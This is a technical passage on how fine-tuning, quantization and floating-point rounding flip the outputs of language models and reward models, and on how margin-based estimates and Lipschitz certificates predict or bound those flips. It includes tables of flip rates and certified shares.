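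| Training method | Mean shrinkage of the lead, in logits | Pairs reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.600 | 15.40% |
| With a penalty for changing these tokens' relative probabilities | 0.268 | 7.41% |
| With a penalty for shrinking leads | 0.110 | 5.65% |

The bound is loose for these models. In the bottom row, E[S]/τ alone exceeds the observed 5.65% for any τ below 1.95, and a larger τ makes the bound count every pair with a lead smaller than τ as reversed. The middle-row model stayed closer to the original probabilities than the bottom-row model but reversed more pairs. As with the rotated vectors, a smaller average change in output didn't mean fewer flips.

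The corollary can also account for a later change to the model, such as rounding the fine-tuned model. If this change moves each logit by at most η, the last term becomes E[S]/(τ − 2η), provided τ exceeds 2η. The factor of 2 is the flip constant for the maximum norm.

### Estimates that assume typical errors

Two other studies predict flips from the typical size of the errors. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested language models that always choose the token with the largest logit. They ran each model in two 16-bit number formats, FP16 and the less precise BF16. Across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters and three benchmarks, 49% to 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats.

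A single flipped token can change everything after it, so the flip rate per token may be much lower than the share of answers that change. For TinyLlama, the smallest model, the answers to 59 of 100 maths problems changed. A flip rate of 0.35% per token would be enough to produce this if flips were independent and every answer ran to the limit of 256 tokens.

Du and colleagues estimate that the flip probability is at most about P(γ < σ), where γ is the margin and σ is the root mean square change of a logit (0.026 for TinyLlama). They call this an approximation, and it can fail as a bound because an average over 32,000 logits doesn't limit the change in the two whose order decides the token. The token is guaranteed not to change if the margin exceeds twice the largest logit change, but Du and colleagues consider this condition too loose for deciding when to recompute a token.

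Their measurements do show how much the margin matters. Where TinyLlama's answers first diverged, the typical margin was 0.039, compared with 5.733 at matched positions in answers that agreed. The numerical error inside the network was about the same in both groups (1.02 and 1.14). Recomputing the last layer in 32-bit arithmetic whenever the margin fell below 0.001 raised the number of identical answers from 41 to 63. The margin at the first different token exceeded this threshold in 29 of the 59 diverging answers, so the correction didn't run there.

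Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied reward models, which score candidate answers so that a developer can select the best one or train another model. The margin is the difference between two answers' scores. If σ is now the standard deviation of the change in this difference, they estimate

P(flip at margin γ) ≈ Φ(−γ/σ).

This would be exact if the change were Gaussian, had mean zero and didn't depend on the margin. The test covered 30 combinations of eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and four methods of quantizing weights to four bits. Depending on the combination, quantization flipped 1.1% to 12.3% of the preferences on a benchmark of 2,985 answer pairs, and 88.9% to 100% of the flips had a margin below 2σ.

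Accuracy can stay almost the same despite these flips. One model changed its preference on 119 pairs, about 4%, but 60 of the changes were for the worse and 59 for the better, so its accuracy moved by only 0.03 percentage points. When the original and quantized versions each chose the best of 64 answers to 1,000 maths problems, they chose different answers half the time. Most of the differing answers still reached the same final result, which differed on only 4.5% of the problems.

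The Gaussian estimate was too high in all 30 combinations. These examples use one half of the pairs to measure σ and the other half to count flips:

| Model and four-bit method | Observed flips | Gaussian estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters, INT4-RTN | 12.46% | 15.73% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters, NF4 | 7.47% | 11.76% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, NF4 | 3.77% | 7.29% |
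| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters, NF4 | 1.21% | 2.13% |

The estimate still isn't a bound. Shewale and colleagues also tested ordinary language models by asking them to choose between two answers, and the estimate was too low in two of six cases. In one, it predicted a flip rate of 23.6% when the actual rate was 37.6%. These models flipped preferences at margins of 3σ to 5σ, which a Gaussian change almost never reaches.

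A guarantee has to allow for such heavy tails. At a margin of 4σ, the Gaussian estimate of the flip probability is 0.003%, but Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that it is at most 5.9%. Even this bound requires the change to have mean zero and standard deviation σ at that margin.

### Why margins predict these flips

In Shewale and colleagues' benchmark results for a reward model, a randomly chosen flipped pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped pair 92.7% of the time. Margins predict flips well here because they vary much more than the errors do. With a given quantization method, every comparison uses the same rounded weights, so the errors tend to be similar in size, while the margins range from zero to many times σ. TinyLlama shows the same contrast.

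Any formula that falls as the margin grows puts the comparisons in the same order, including a Markov flip bound that uses one mean for all of them, so good ordering is no evidence that a formula's probabilities are right. Measuring the overall flip rate on 200 calibration problems predicted the rate on similar data with an average error of 0.99 percentage points, compared with 2.35 for the Gaussian estimate. When Shewale and colleagues moved between two different datasets, the Gaussian estimate was more accurate because it uses the new dataset's margins. It was off by 0.59 and 1.10 points in the two directions, while the measured rate was off by 3.40 points in both.

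A single σ, like an average taken from calibration images, can be badly misleading when the error depends on the margin. Suppose 10% of comparisons have a margin of 1, and only these change, by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation 1. Over all comparisons, σ is √0.1, or 0.316. With this σ, the Gaussian estimate of the flip rate at a margin of 1 is 0.08% and Cantelli's upper bound is 9%, but the true rate is 16%. The close-call theorem still holds because it bounds only the overall flip rate.

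The reward models show some dependence of this kind. On the smallest one, INT4-RTN shrank margins by about 41%. Shrinkage alone can't reverse a preference, but it leaves less margin for the remaining noise to overcome. Shrinkage also inflates σ, and the two effects can cancel. If margins have mean zero and standard deviation 1 and the remaining noise has standard deviation 0.3, σ is √(0.41² + 0.3²) = 0.51. The correct comparison is between 0.59γ and 0.3, which is the same as comparing γ with 0.51. This may be why a formula with an explicit shrinkage term predicted flips better in only 17 of the 30 combinations.

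Preferences that were initially wrong also flipped more often. Among margins below 2σ on the same model, INT4-RTN reversed 30.7% of the wrong preferences and 16.1% of the correct ones. Smaller margins among the wrong preferences could explain part of this difference, but the errors may also be biased in one direction.

### When rounding breaks the Lipschitz bound

Rounding also affects the deterministic certificate. Computers round after almost every operation, so two inputs on either side of a rounding point can give outputs that differ by a whole rounding step, however close the inputs are. This can violate a Lipschitz bound, which requires the output difference to shrink with the input difference.

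*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, first released in March 2026, therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding error separately. Let E₀ bound the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and let E₁ bound it at every input within the budget. The exact margin at the original input is at least γ − E₀, where γ is the computed margin. Moving to another input within the budget can lower the exact margin by up to cLε, and rounding there can take away another E₁. The label is safe if

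γ > cLε + E₀ + E₁.

The margin has to cover rounding error twice, once for each of the two computed outputs that the certificate compares. The method finds E₀ and E₁ by tracking the largest possible error through the layers. It also checks that no number becomes too large for the number format.

The older certificate ignores rounding, but this seems harmless in practice for ordinary networks in 32-bit arithmetic. The paper reports false certificates only for distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and an attack on certified test images at the usual budgets found none.

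Someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. In the paper's experiment, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelling the effect in the output layer changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the huge intermediate values cause large rounding errors. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the exact-arithmetic certificate covered 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of the certified images, the attack found another image within the perturbation budget that received a different label. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued. The new check rejected all of them.

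Accounting for rounding reduces the share of images that can be certified. The last column uses an additional 64-bit run of the network to tighten the error bounds:

| Test images | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, with rounding | Certified, with the 64-bit run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

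The certified share fell most on CIFAR-10 because the rounding bounds grow with the size of the input, while cLε grows with the budget. On CIFAR-10, the bounds start from an input size about 207 times the budget. For a network of the same design that classifies handwritten characters, the ratio was 35 and the certified share fell by only 1.2 percentage points. In 16-bit arithmetic, the rounding bounds were so large that the method certified no images.
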